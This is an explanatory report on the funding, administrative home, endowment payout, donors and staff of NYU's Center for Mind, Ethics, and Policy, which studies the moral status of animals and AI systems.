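# NYU's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy: its funding and institutional structure

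## What the center is and where it sits within New York University

The Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy (CMEP) is a research center at New York University (NYU). Its staff and affiliated professors study the minds of animals and AI systems and ask what humans owe them. It began in fall 2022 as the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program (the MEP Program) and relaunched in fall 2024 as a permanent center with a $6 million endowment. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who teaches in NYU's Department of Environmental Studies, has directed it under both names.

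### What the center studies

The stated mission of the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy is to advance understanding of the consciousness, sentience and sapience of nonhumans, and of their moral, legal and political status. The center does this through research, teaching, outreach and "field building", which in practice means bringing more scholars into the subject. It pays special attention to invertebrates and AI systems. Sebo told Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, that when the program began, most people already accepted that mammals and birds were probably sentient but were skeptical about other animals.

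A being has moral status (Sebo also writes "moral standing") if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Sebo used his dog as an example in a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025). A possession matters because of what it does for its owner, but what happens to the dog matters to the dog itself, so Sebo has responsibilities to the dog as well as any he has to other people about it.

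Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this status. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy's *Research Agenda* sets out three of the main candidates: sentience, roughly the capacity for good and bad experiences such as pleasure and pain; consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience of any kind; and robust agency, the ability to set and pursue one's own goals. Scientists also disagree about which nonhumans have any of these. Sebo argues for giving at least a little consideration to any being with a realistic, non-negligible chance of mattering. This might include plants, fungi and microscopic organisms, a result he accepts. The center's agenda is more open than its director's view, since it covers questions about the harm of wrongly including a being as well as of wrongly leaving one out. It also covers how much different beings matter (an elephant compared with an ant,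 for example), what humans owe them, and which laws and institutions would have to change.

AI welfare concerns whether AI systems have interests of their own, and what would follow if they did. AI safety, by contrast, concerns whether AI development is safe and beneficial for humans and other animals. The center's best-known contribution on AI welfare is *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a November 2024 report by Robert Long, Sebo and eight colleagues, which CMEP co-sponsored with the research organization Eleos AI. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argues that some AI systems may soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and that AI companies should start assessing their systems and preparing policies. It does not claim that any AI system is already conscious or robustly agentic. "We're not arguing that ChatGPT is conscious right now," Toni Sims, a CMEP researcher and co-author, told Washington Square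 News shortly before the report came out.

A faculty affiliate need not share Sebo's views on AI. In 2026 Ned Block, an NYU philosopher and one of the MEP Program's original faculty affiliates, wrote in *Nature* with the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious and that researchers should, by default, not treat it as such. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) criticized the sharp line the three drew between intelligence and consciousness. In *Could AI become conscious?*, Mitchell (2026) agreed with them about current systems but wrote that the claim about future ones "feels like a stretch".

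### From program to center

On September 19, 2022, NYU Animal Studies told its mailing list about "a new partner program" in *Announcing the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program* (2022). The group said the program would conduct foundational research on nonhuman minds "with special focus on invertebrates and AIs". Sofia Fogel (2022), the program's coordinator, posted nearly the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. When a reader asked how the program would divide its attention between invertebrates and AI, Sebo replied that early research would mostly address questions that matter for both, and that the program would put AI first where it had to choose. He added that a second program, "more on the animal side", would follow within a week. This was the Wild Animal Welfare Program.

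In the comments on *NYU Launches Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, a reader asked whether the program was a degree. Sebo answered that it would focus on research and outreach and that there were no plans for a degree or certificate, though he might consider one later. For the first year he wanted a research agenda, a few research projects and some public events. One of those events was a workshop for early-career researchers on animal and AI consciousness. Each author chosen for it would receive $500 and a paid trip to a consciousness conference at NYU in June 2023.

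The program became a center two years later. Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024) reported the change in July and said that Sebo would lead the center. The director and subject stayed the same, but the center announced in its notice of its 2024 annual report that it had become "a permanent center".

NYU's distinction between a program and a center is only partly public. The clearest rule appears in guidelines from the NYU School of Professional Studies, which has no evident connection to CMEP. According to the school, the central administration currently requires an endowed fund of at least $5 million for any new center and $10 million for an institute. A center also needs a formal proposal. The guidelines define labs, centers and institutes, but not programs.

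CMEP's endowment clears that $5 million minimum, so the gift may well have made the new title possible. This is an inference, because the guidelines are undated, the School of Professional Studies wrote them for its own faculty, and Arts & Science, the part of NYU that contains Environmental Studies, does not appear to have published an equivalent. Requirements also vary between schools. NYU Steinhardt's *What is a Steinhardt Research Center?*, from the university's school of education, culture and human development, sets no endowment minimum. Steinhardt wants a core of at least five faculty and a wider group of at least ten, drawn from more than one unit, and typically five to ten outside grants. It advises professors who collaborate within a single department that they do not need a center.

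### The administrative home

Good but somewhat scattered evidence places the center in the Department of Environmental Studies. Washington Square News (2024) reported in early September that CMEP would replace the program "at the College of Arts and Science", and a later article in the same paper named Environmental Studies as the program's department. Neither article establishes whether the new center stayed in that department. The best confirmation comes from a sister organization, the NYU Center for Environmental and Animal Protection (CEAP), whose homepage includes publications from as late as 2025 and describes CMEP as "located in the same department".

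In May 2026, the website of NYU Animal Studies, which is housed in Environmental Studies, still listed the center under its old name, the MEP Program. The listing is weak evidence of where the center sits within NYU, because the same list of "relevant programs" includes two law school projects.

NYU's general directories are even less helpful. CMEP does not appear in the A–Z list of research centers on NYU's main website as of February 2026, or in the Arts and Science list in the university bulletin, NYU's *Research Centers and Institutes*, as of July 2026. A July 2024 copy of an earlier Arts & Science page, NYU Arts & Science's *Research Centers & Institutes*, does include CMEP, but the copy survives on an unrelated website, so it is a lead rather than proof. CMEP is probably missing from the official lists because nobody keeps them complete. Both also leave out CEAP, which has operated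 since 2018, and the Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, which has held public events at NYU for years.

None of these pages names the person Sebo reports to as director. It might be the department chair or a dean, but NYU does not appear to have published which. The center's formal type is also unclear. The NYU School of Professional Studies distinguishes school-based centers, which are funded by their own school or from outside NYU, from "provostial" centers, which receive resources from the provost, the university's chief academic officer. CMEP's departmental home and outside endowment fit the school-based type, but school-based centers are meant to draw mainly on one school's faculty, and CMEP's affiliates also come from law, business and public health.

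### Sebo's appointments and the co-sponsoring centers

According to Sebo's *Curriculum vitae* (2026), his main post is associate professor of environmental studies, which he has held since 2023, after six years in clinical professorships in the same department. His doctorate, from NYU in 2011, is in philosophy. He has also been an affiliated professor of bioethics, medical ethics and philosophy since 2017, and of law since 2022. These affiliations are his own and do not make CMEP a unit of the philosophy department or the law school.

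Sebo's affiliations help explain whom he works with. He is a faculty fellow at the law school's Guarini Center, which works on environmental, energy and land use law, according to the center's *Jeff Sebo* profile. Katrina Wyman, who co-directs the Guarini Center, was among the MEP Program's first affiliates. In 2023, the Guarini Center and the Wild Animal Welfare Program jointly urged the White House budget office to count wild animals' welfare when agencies weigh costs and benefits.

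Other NYU centers have co-sponsored individual events. On October 13, 2022, the MEP Program held a public talk by the philosopher David Chalmers on whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are sentient. *Past Events*, the events page of the Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness, lists the MEP Program as organizer and that center, the Minds, Brains, and Machines Initiative, and the Center for Bioethics as co-sponsors. Chalmers co-directs the Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness and was also an affiliate of the MEP Program. Co-sponsorship shows shared interests and perhaps shared costs, though the announcements do not mention money, and it gives the co-sponsors no evident role in running the program.

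Event listings are also an unreliable guide to the center's structure because they describe the organizers' roles inconsistently. For a panel that December on how to test nonhumans for consciousness, with Jonathan Birch and Susan Schneider, the same events page lists the MEP Program as organizer and the Center for Bioethics as one of three co-sponsors. *Investigating Nonhuman Consciousness*, the notice from the bioethics center's school, NYU School of Global Public Health, lists the program and the center as joint hosts.

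### How three related groups divide the work

The NYU programs closest to CMEP are CEAP and the Wild Animal Welfare Program. CEAP, the oldest of the three, works on the overlap between environmental and animal protection, especially in food and land use. Its researchers have modeled greenhouse gas emissions from cropland and supported a ban on octopus farming in Hawaii, and it also gives grants to outside researchers. The Wild Animal Welfare Program, which Sebo directs jointly with Becca Franks, an animal welfare scientist in Environmental Studies, examines what wild animals are like, how humans affect them and how humans could treat them better. CMEP studies the more basic questions of which beings have minds and moral status, and it is the only one of the three with AI systems as a central subject.

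A question about whether insects can suffer belongs to the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy (CMEP), while a proposal to change how cities build around wildlife would more naturally go to CEAP or the Wild Animal Welfare Program. CMEP accordingly refers readers to those two for much of its team's practical work on food systems and infrastructure. The work still overlaps. CMEP's list of publications includes the 2023 comment on wild animals and cost-benefit analysis, and the MEP Program and the Wild Animal Welfare Program jointly hosted NYU's *The Emerging Science of Animal Consciousness*, the launch event for a 2024 declaration on animal consciousness.

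The two centers share leadership more than subject matter, and the overlap grew in 2024. Dale Jamieson, the philosopher who founded CEAP, had already retired from his professorship, and the NYU Center for Environmental and Animal Protection's *CEAP Annual Report* (2022) lists him as professor emeritus. He stayed on at CEAP, and UC San Diego (2024) still listed him as its director among the participants in an April 2024 meeting on conservation. Sebo became deputy director in 2023 and took over as director when Jamieson stepped down in 2024, the same year the MEP Program became a center.

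Sebo shares the leadership of CEAP. Its staff page, NYU's *People*, lists the sociologist Colin Jerolmack as research director and an executive committee that includes Franks and Sonali McDermid, the chair of Environmental Studies. In the reshuffle, Sebo gave up the directorship of the Animal Studies master's program, which Franks now holds. By March 2026 he had also become director of a Food Impact Program through CEAP and principal investigator for two other projects, one on animals and the media and one on development that makes room for wildlife. CEAP and CMEP share an administrative team, which CEAP credits with "increasing capacity and efficiency for both centers".

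## Grants in the program years and what Open Philanthropy paid for

The MEP Program had money from its first year. It had a coordinator, Sofia Fogel, and offered to pay the authors chosen for its workshop. The home page of the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy lists publications going back to 2022 to which the center says it contributed "funding, authorship, or both," but it does not identify which ones received money. The page credits the 2024 endowment but does not appear to name a funder for the two years before it.

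Open Philanthropy is the most obvious candidate for the MEP Program's funder. It is a large grantmaker that has long funded both animal welfare and AI safety, and it paid for the other program Sebo launched that fall, the Wild Animal Welfare Program. But its public records show no money for the MEP Program, so it is fairly unlikely that it funded both.

### The two grants to the Wild Animal Welfare Program

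Usually, Open Philanthropy's staff choose and recommend a grant, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, pays it. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

A November 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's list of NYU grants has nine entries, totaling about $4.4 million. None of the titles mentions the MEP Program. Nearly half the money went to a cybersecurity benchmark for language models, the only entry from the AI budget. Four entries are for work on animals, all of which Becca Franks led or co-led. She received two grants totaling $220,840 for research on fish welfare, in 2019 and 2020, before Open Philanthropy supported the program she directs with Sebo. The copy would not include any grants Coefficient Giving has made since then, but those would have come too late to pay for a program that became a center in 2024.

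The first grant to the Wild Animal Welfare Program was for $300,000 in August 2022, a month before Sebo announced the program. According to Open Philanthropy's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program* (2022), the money was for workshops and other activities to build an academic field on how human activity and environmental change affect the welfare of wild animals, and how people could improve their interactions with them.

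The second grant, for $200,000, followed in July 2024. Its stated purpose was broader, covering research and outreach on wild animals as well as more field-building. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* lists it as an "exit grant", a departing funder's last grant, and as operational support, which normally means help with running costs.

Both grants came from the Farm Animal Welfare budget, although they funded work on wild animals. Neither grant description mentions AI, consciousness or moral status.

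Someone could easily credit this money mistakenly to the MEP Program. Sebo announced the two programs about a week apart, and he directed one and co-directed the other. The team page of the NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy lists Fogel as coordinator of both, and Toni Sims, the researcher who co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, also works for both.

The grants may also have helped the MEP Program indirectly, through the shared staff. If the grants paid part of Fogel's salary, for example, the MEP Program may have found it easier to keep a coordinator. This is speculation, because NYU does not appear to have published how the two programs split such costs.

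### Why the list does not settle the question

Open Philanthropy's database was never a complete record of the money it influenced. Alexander Berger, who runs the organization, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the database generally leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy advises for donors other than Good Ventures. He did not want to take undue credit for those donors' giving or confuse it with Good Ventures' own. He called the database "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the work as a whole and said that Open Philanthropy might retire it.

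So another donor could have funded the MEP Program on Open Philanthropy's advice without leaving an entry. This is less likely for 2022 and 2023 than for now, because Open Philanthropy began to work in earnest with donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, when they supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed.

Sam Bowman, who works on language models, is one of the center's faculty affiliates, and the team page lists Open Philanthropy among the funders of his research. But none of the nine titles on the NYU list mentions him. The money may have gone through another institution, or it may be listed under a title that does not identify him. Open Philanthropy can apparently fund an NYU professor, and perhaps a program, without a recognizable entry under NYU's name.

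There is some evidence in the other direction. Open Philanthropy had no obvious budget for much of what the MEP Program did. The Farm Animal Welfare budget might have covered invertebrates, since Open Philanthropy was then supporting research on farmed shrimp and insects. But in mid-2024, the moral status of AI systems was still only a possible new area that its staff wanted to explore, so a grant to the MEP Program would have required an exception for about half of the program's subject matter. Funders do make such exceptions, but less often than they make ordinary grants, and an ordinary grant from Good Ventures' money should have appeared on the list.

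### Good Ventures leaves wild animal welfare

The exit grant resulted from a decision by Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy. In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not expand into new causes in the near term. It did not name the sub-causes. It said that it had grown quickly and stretched itself too thin, since each new area took up its leaders' time, and that it now wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies on which "our leaders feel more bought in".

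Good Ventures added that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. This is slightly at odds with the remark about what its leaders felt bought into. Perhaps they doubted the causes, or were at least less enthusiastic about them, but didn't think any particular grantee had done badly.

A staff member of the research group Rethink Priorities reported in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...* that the sub-causes Good Ventures had left included wild animals and farmed invertebrates. Its exit had a large effect on the small field of wild animal welfare. Wild Animal Initiative, a nonprofit that conducts and funds research on wild animals' welfare, told prospective donors in *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had supplied more than half its budget. The exit grant extended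 Open Philanthropy's support for the NYU program to August 2025.

The Navigation Fund had given $5 million toward CMEP's endowment in May 2024, as *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy* reported. Later that year, it made a non-binding commitment to sustain funding through the end of 2026 for the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal team could no longer support. For the Wild Animal Welfare Program, this meant about $200,000 a year for roughly a year and a half after Open Philanthropy's money ran out, close to what the program had been receiving. Wild Animal Initiative expected about $1 million for the second half of 2026.

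Rethink Priorities received a commitment for its work on insects, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding. The Navigation Fund planned to wait until late 2026 to decide whether to support any of these groups in 2027.

It has probably kept its promise to the NYU program, but the public evidence is indirect. The program was still active after August 2025 and planned a public event for November 14, the day before a student summit at CMEP. This does not show who was paying, because the program has had at least one other funder. *A Project of the NYU Wild Animal Welfare Program* announced a grant from the New York Community Trust for the WILD Lab, a project led by Sebo on how cities' infrastructure affects wild animals. There is no sign that any of that grant went to CMEP.

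Wild Animal Initiative's record is not much clearer on whether replacement money had arrived. In late 2025 the group told donors that other funders were starting to fill some of the gaps, but did not name them. Its *13 new research grants awarded* (2026) announced $727,658 for new projects on June 23, 2026. The group could have made these awards without money from the Navigation Fund, because its last Open Philanthropy grant was due to run until June 30.

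### Digital minds

Good Ventures' decision also affected work on "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have moral status. Open Philanthropy's staff had hoped to start funding research on the subject, but Good Ventures, which had never properly entered the area, decided in 2024 not to pay for it.

The Rethink Priorities staff member thought the change had also cost the group significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. They did not say whether the group had lost a grant it already held or one it had hoped to receive.

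The decision made Good Ventures an unlikely source of money for Sebo's programs, because it would no longer fund work on wild animals or farmed invertebrates and would not start funding work on AI welfare. The MEP Program already had its endowment, which reduced its exposure.

Good Ventures changed its position on digital minds the following year. By October 1, 2025, it was open to supporting digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended, although Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which part of its budget would cover the work or whether to invite applications. The Digital Minds Newsletter, in its review of 2025, more cautiously wrote that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work. There seems to have been no similar change for wild animals, since Wild Animal Initiative still said in late 2025 that Open Philanthropy had exited the area.

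CMEP would be a natural applicant under the new policy, as it is one of the few university centers that work on AI welfare. The November 2025 list includes no NYU grant for digital minds, but it dates from only about a month after the policy change, so the absence is weak evidence about what Coefficient Giving has done since.

### Money for affiliates' own projects

Other funders mentioned in connection with the MEP Program supported individual professors' work rather than the program itself. The Templeton World Charity Foundation is the easiest to mistake for a funder of the program because it awarded a grant to Claudia Passos-Ferreira, an NYU bioethicist and faculty affiliate, for a project on a very similar subject.

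Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What do theories of consciousness predict about consciousness in animals, infants, and machines?* describes the plan for Passos-Ferreira's team to examine whether leading theories of consciousness make clear predictions about which beings are conscious. These theories include global workspace theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its content becomes available to many parts of the mind at once, and integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system works as a unified whole. The team would then assess whether the predictions are conceptually sound and testable.

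The foundation names Passos-Ferreira as the project's leader and NYU as her institution, and its project description does not mention the MEP Program. In her acknowledgments, she credits the money to the project by name, as grant TWCF0561. The program may well have benefited from an affiliate having time and money to work on its central questions, but that is different from having the money in its own budget.

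The same is true of Bowman, whose other funders include the US National Science Foundation, Google, Apple and Samsung. Counting every affiliate's funders as funders of the center would make CMEP appear to be backed by several large technology companies, and these grants are not evidence that it is.

The unexplained sum is probably modest. Open Philanthropy gave the Wild Animal Welfare Program $500,000 for about three years, and that program shared staff with the MEP Program and ran similar events. If the MEP Program cost about as much per year, it would have needed somewhat more than $300,000 between fall 2022 and fall 2024. This estimate is rough because the Wild Animal Welfare Program may have had other income and the MEP Program may have spent more on research. A sum of that size could have come from the university or a few private donors without leaving a public record.

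## The 2024 endowment and its two donors

The center's funding is much easier to trace from May 2024, when the CMEP Endowment Fund opened with $5 million from the Navigation Fund, an American foundation, and $1 million from Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit. The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program announced the gifts on May 31, called its future "secured" and invited other supporters to contribute.

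It is not clear whether anyone has added to the endowment. The NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy still put it at $6 million when looking back on 2024, so any gifts in the rest of that year were probably too small to change the total much. Neither the center nor NYU appears to have announced a later addition.

### How the endowment pays out

A university invests an endowment and spends only part of its value each year. CMEP is therefore entitled to a yearly payout, not the full $6 million, and the size of that payout depends mostly on NYU's general rules.

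NYU invests its endowed funds in one pool of stocks, bonds, hedge funds, private equity and real estate. The pool was worth $6.74 billion at the end of August 2024, according to NYU's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplemental Information*, so CMEP's fund made up less than a thousandth of it. The trustees approve a spending rate once a year. NYU applies this rate to the average market value over the previous 12 quarters and releases the resulting amount for spending, while the rest stays invested.

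The rate was about 4.5% in both the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years. On the original gifts, that gives:

4.5% × $6,000,000 = $270,000 a year

The real figure will be somewhat different. The trustees may have changed the rate since 2024, and the donors may have set their own, which would override NYU's. The fund will also not have 12 quarters of history until 2027, and NYU does not explain in its statements how it averages younger funds. None of this is likely to change the sum much. Any rate between 4% and 5% would produce $240,000 to $300,000 a year. US colleges and universities spent an average of 4.9% in fiscal 2025, according to the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, and at that rate CMEP would receive $294,000.

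Averaging is meant to protect the center's budget from sudden changes in the market. If the fund were worth $6 million for eleven quarters and then fell 20% to $4.8 million in the twelfth, a payout based on the current value would drop from $270,000 to $216,000. With the 12-quarter average, it would drop only to $265,500. If prices never recovered, the payout would keep shrinking for almost three more years until it reached $216,000.

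The payout should roughly keep up with inflation over the long run but probably not grow much faster. NYU expects its pension plans' investments to return 6% to 7% a year. If the endowment earned about the same, 1.5% to 2.5% would remain after each year's payout, which is close to ordinary inflation. The pool returned about 15% in the year to August 2024, but CMEP's fund was only a few months old by then and would have missed most of the gain.

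### What New York law allows

Although the endowment is called "permanent," state law gives NYU discretion over how much of it to spend. The New York State Senate's *Appropriation for expenditure or accumulation of endowment fund; rules of construction* lets a university spend as much of an endowment as it considers prudent for the fund's purpose and duration. The university must consider eight factors where relevant, including inflation, expected returns and its other resources, and keep a record of how it did so.

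The nearest thing to a ceiling on spending is a legal presumption that a university acted imprudently if it spends more than 7% of a fund's average value in a year. The average covers at least five years, or the fund's lifetime if it is newer, and the university can try to rebut the presumption. On $6 million the threshold is $420,000, well above what NYU would spend at its usual rate. Staying under 7% does not create a presumption that the spending was prudent.

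The university can also prudently spend some of the original $6 million, unless the donors limited this in the gift instrument, the document that sets the terms of the gift. Under the statute, a donor's instruction to "preserve the principal intact" creates a permanent endowment but does not by itself prevent such spending. To limit spending, the donor has to state a specific rate or amount in the gift instrument, or expressly override the general rule there.

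This matters most when a fund is "underwater", meaning worth less than the original gift. New funds are especially at risk because they have no past gains to offset losses. CMEP's fund seems to have avoided this in its first months. At the end of August 2024, New York University had six underwater funds, but the original gifts to all six totaled $272,000, so a $6 million fund cannot have been among them.

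### What the payout might cover

Neither the center nor NYU appears to have published a budget for CMEP's payout, but salaries elsewhere in the field suggest how many researchers it could support. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offers researchers at universities $55,000 to $100,000 a year, plus benefits and a research budget worth 10% of salary. At the top of that range, two researchers and their research budgets would cost $220,000 before benefits, leaving CMEP $50,000 for benefits and everything else. At the bottom, four would cost $242,000, leaving $28,000, which would probably not cover their benefits.

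The payout could support perhaps two or three people, or a smaller staff and some events, assuming that Sebo's salary comes mainly from his department, as is usual for a professor who also directs a center. That is a useful amount for a center that focuses on philosophy and needs no laboratory. It is also about $100,000 a year more than Open Philanthropy gave the Wild Animal Welfare Program.

The endowment is too small to fund much growth, however. At a 4.5% payout, each extra $100,000 of yearly spending would require about $2.2 million in new endowment. Few donors to a small field can give that much at once, so the center would more likely fund a new project with a grant that lasts a year or two. The endowment can keep the center open between such grants, but the center would still need them to do much more than it did as a program.

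NYU could in principle make up a shortfall, but it has less room to do so than it did in 2024. The university, excluding its hospital system, had an operating deficit of $398.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *State Environmental Quality Review (SEQR) Determination* (Stein, 2026), written for the state authority that issues NYU's bonds. In 2022 it had a surplus of $53.3 million. The deficit should not threaten the endowment, assuming the donors restricted their gifts to CMEP, as the fund's name suggests, but it could make NYU less willing to pay for staff or events from its general budget.

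### The Navigation Fund

The Navigation Fund's money comes from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency billionaire who co-founded the payment networks Ripple and Stellar. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, shows that the foundation took in $1.31 billion in 2023. It still had about $1.3 billion at the end of 2024, according to Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund* (the foundation's legal name), a profile that draws on its 2024 tax return. The gift to CMEP was less than half a percent of that amount.

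The $5 million for NYU was about a seventh of what the foundation gave away in 2024. Grantable counts nine grants that year, totaling $35.1 million.

Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, another profile of the foundation, supports the center's account of the gift. It lists $5 million to New York University, the third-largest total for any recipient, but does not give the purpose. The top three totals add up to more than the foundation gave in 2024, so they probably include 2023 as well. NYU's $5 million cannot all date from 2023, because Grantable's figures imply that the foundation gave only about $4.1 million that year. The amount, recipient and timing all fit the endowment, so this is very likely the same gift.

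When it launched, the foundation named five causes: safe AI, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. AI welfare was not one of them, but CMEP combines two of the foundation's interests. The foundation later joined Polaris and Longview Philanthropy in funding fellowships on digital sentience, so its interest in the subject seems to go beyond a single gift. Impala describes the foundation's funding as "by invitation only", so the foundation probably already knew Sebo's work and wanted more of it.

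### Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures

The smaller donor began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and has since become Macroscopic Ventures. The source for the first two names is *Polaris Ventures*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's community-edited wiki.

According to the same entry, Polaris had about $200 million in July 2022. The entry does not include the original source of the money. Polaris's early grants mostly concerned how AI systems and the people who control them might cooperate or come into conflict. They included a $15 million commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million to help start a laboratory on the same subject at Carnegie Mellon University.

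Macroscopic's interest in AI welfare is more explicit than the Navigation Fund's. A 2026 version of the EA Forum's wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures* lists improving AI welfare as one of the nonprofit's main aims, along with reducing the risks of conflict and of AI misuse by malevolent or fanatical people. Its profile on the jobs site Idealist adds animal welfare. When the gift was new, Washington Square News quoted Polaris's aim of building "compassion for all sentient beings", which is close to CMEP's purpose.

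The nonprofit has been growing fast. According to the wiki, it made around $30 million in grants in 2025, and on Idealist it says it deploys up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. Granted AI, a grant-listing site and a weaker source, puts its 2024 grants at about $10 million. If that is right, CMEP's $1 million was about a tenth of the nonprofit's grants that year.

Polaris may also have supported the MEP Program before the endowment, which would help explain who paid for the program's first two years. Granted AI and the 2026 wiki entry list the program among Macroscopic's past grantees. But neither gives a date or an amount, and the program still had that name when Polaris made its 2024 gift, so the listings could easily refer to that gift. The wiki's December 2023 version named the Cooperative AI Foundation and Carnegie Mellon but not the MEP Program, which is slight evidence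 for this reading, although it may have left out a small grant.

### The Anthropic investments

Macroscopic reportedly invested in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. The EA Forum wiki's entry on Anthropic lists the Center for Emerging Risk Research as an investor in the company's first two large funding rounds, the $124 million Series A and the $580 million Series B. Anthropic confirmed the Series B total in its own announcement. The wiki's 2026 entry on Macroscopic also lists both investments.

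The two entries come from the same wiki, so they are not really independent evidence, but the claim is specific and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. More importantly, neither entry gives the size of the investment. The phrase "past investments" in the 2026 entry could mean that Macroscopic has sold its shares or only that it bought them some time ago. An early stake in Anthropic might explain how a nonprofit with $200 million in 2022 can now plan to deploy up to $100 million a year, but this is a guess.

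Such investments were common among early funders of AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures also invested in Anthropic's Series A. CMEP would have had trouble finding a large donor who cared about AI minds and had no connection to the companies building them.

### Could the donors influence the research?

The endowment gives reasonable grounds for concern. Two donors supplied the whole founding sum, and both wanted more work on the moral status of animals or AI systems. The Navigation Fund's share alone would have met the School of Professional Studies' $5 million minimum, so CMEP might not exist in its present form without that donor. Macroscopic also reportedly bought part of an AI company, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which is part of the center's research, recommends what such companies should do.

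If Macroscopic still holds its Anthropic shares, it has a real conflict of interest, but it is unclear which of the center's possible conclusions an Anthropic investor would prefer. If lawmakers came to believe that AI systems deserve protection, AI companies could face new costs and limits on how they train and use their models, which would give an investor a reason to want cautious findings. But a company that already took the issue seriously might look more responsible than its competitors, and talk of conscious AI might make its products seem more impressive. Macroscopic is also a nonprofit, so any gains should go toward its grants and other work rather than to private owners.

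The donors probably have more influence through choosing whom to fund than through pressuring recipients. Sebo's views on giving moral consideration to a wide range of beings were public before the gifts, so the donors could choose a scholar whose approach they liked. A philosopher who thought AI consciousness was a confusion would have been much less likely to receive $6 million from them. This can affect the field without anyone interfering with a paper, because one side of a disagreement gets permanent staff and events while the other relies on whatever time professors can find. Granted AI also lists Eleos AI, the co-sponsor of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, among Macroscopic's grantees. If the listing is correct, Macroscopic has supported both organizations behind the report.

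The best argument against donor influence is that NYU now holds the money. Unless the gift agreement has unusual terms, a donor who disliked the center's conclusions could not end its funding by declining to renew a grant, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding wild animal welfare. The center's affiliates also disagree openly about whether AI could be conscious, which would be harder if the donors expected everyone to hold one view.

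This protection covers only about $270,000 a year. The center needs new money for anything beyond that, and Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund are two of the few funders that support work on AI welfare. The Navigation Fund's commitment to the Wild Animal Welfare Program gives Sebo another reason to want its goodwill. He may never let this affect his work, but the endowment has not removed the incentive.

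The terms of the gifts would help settle how much control the donors kept, but neither NYU nor the donors appear to have published them. An agreement might only name the center and its subject, or it might also fix the payout rate, require regular reports, give the donors a say in choosing the next director, or specify what happens to the money if the center closes. A say in who succeeds Sebo would be much more worrying than a reporting requirement, which is ordinary and mostly harmless, because it would let the donors repeat their original choice long after their gifts.

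## Staff, affiliates and partners since the center opened

CMEP is smaller than its staff list suggests. An older version of the list, *Staff*, apparently from around the time of the relaunch, has three people: Jeff Sebo as director, Sofia Fogel as coordinator and Toni Sims as researcher. By June 2026 the center had added an administrator, Audrey Becker, and a doctoral student, Laurie Sellars.

### The staff and their other jobs

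All five have other work, most of it at NYU. Sebo teaches in Environmental Studies, directs CEAP and co-directs the Wild Animal Welfare Program. Fogel coordinates both CMEP and the Wild Animal Welfare Program, and her Effective Altruism Forum profile also lists CEAP. She also directs a fellowship at the Reducetarian Foundation, a nonprofit that encourages people to eat fewer animal products. Sims works for CMEP and the Wild Animal Welfare Program and does independent and contract research. Becker is program administrator for all three NYU groups.

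Sellars is a PhD student in Environmental Studies who works on aquaculture and wildlife tourism. The center's site lists no title for her, so it is unclear how much she does for CMEP or whether the center pays her.

NYU does not appear to have published how these people divide their time. If Fogel and Becker each split a full-time job evenly among three groups, and Sims split one between two, CMEP would have the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time employees, plus some of Sebo's time and whatever Sellars contributes. The endowment's payout could support roughly that much staff. The true figure could easily be higher or lower, but it is probably well below five.

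The center tried to expand in 2026 by advertising for a full-time researcher to manage its projects, recruit teams for them and help produce reports. According to NYU's *Researcher*, the job would start around April 1 and last six months, with a possible extension, at $60,000 to $70,000 a year. NYU's *Part-time Assistant Research Scholar* (2026) describes a job of 10 to 15 hours a week for three months, at $30 to $50 an hour. The two initial contracts together would cost about $34,000 to $45,000 before benefits.

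The center had apparently not filled the full-time job by March, when its posting *Researcher* (2026) gave a new start date of May 1. The June staff list includes nobody new, but it may be missing a recent hire because it comes from the center's old website. The center had launched a new one early in the year, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*.

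Six months is a short contract for a center with a permanent endowment. Perhaps the endowment payout already goes to existing staff and new jobs depend on grants. An apparently earlier NYU advertisement, also titled *Researcher*, offers some support for this. The job was for one person to work for CMEP, CEAP and the Wild Animal Welfare Program at $40,000 a year, and the advertisement described all three as "multiple grant-funded programs".

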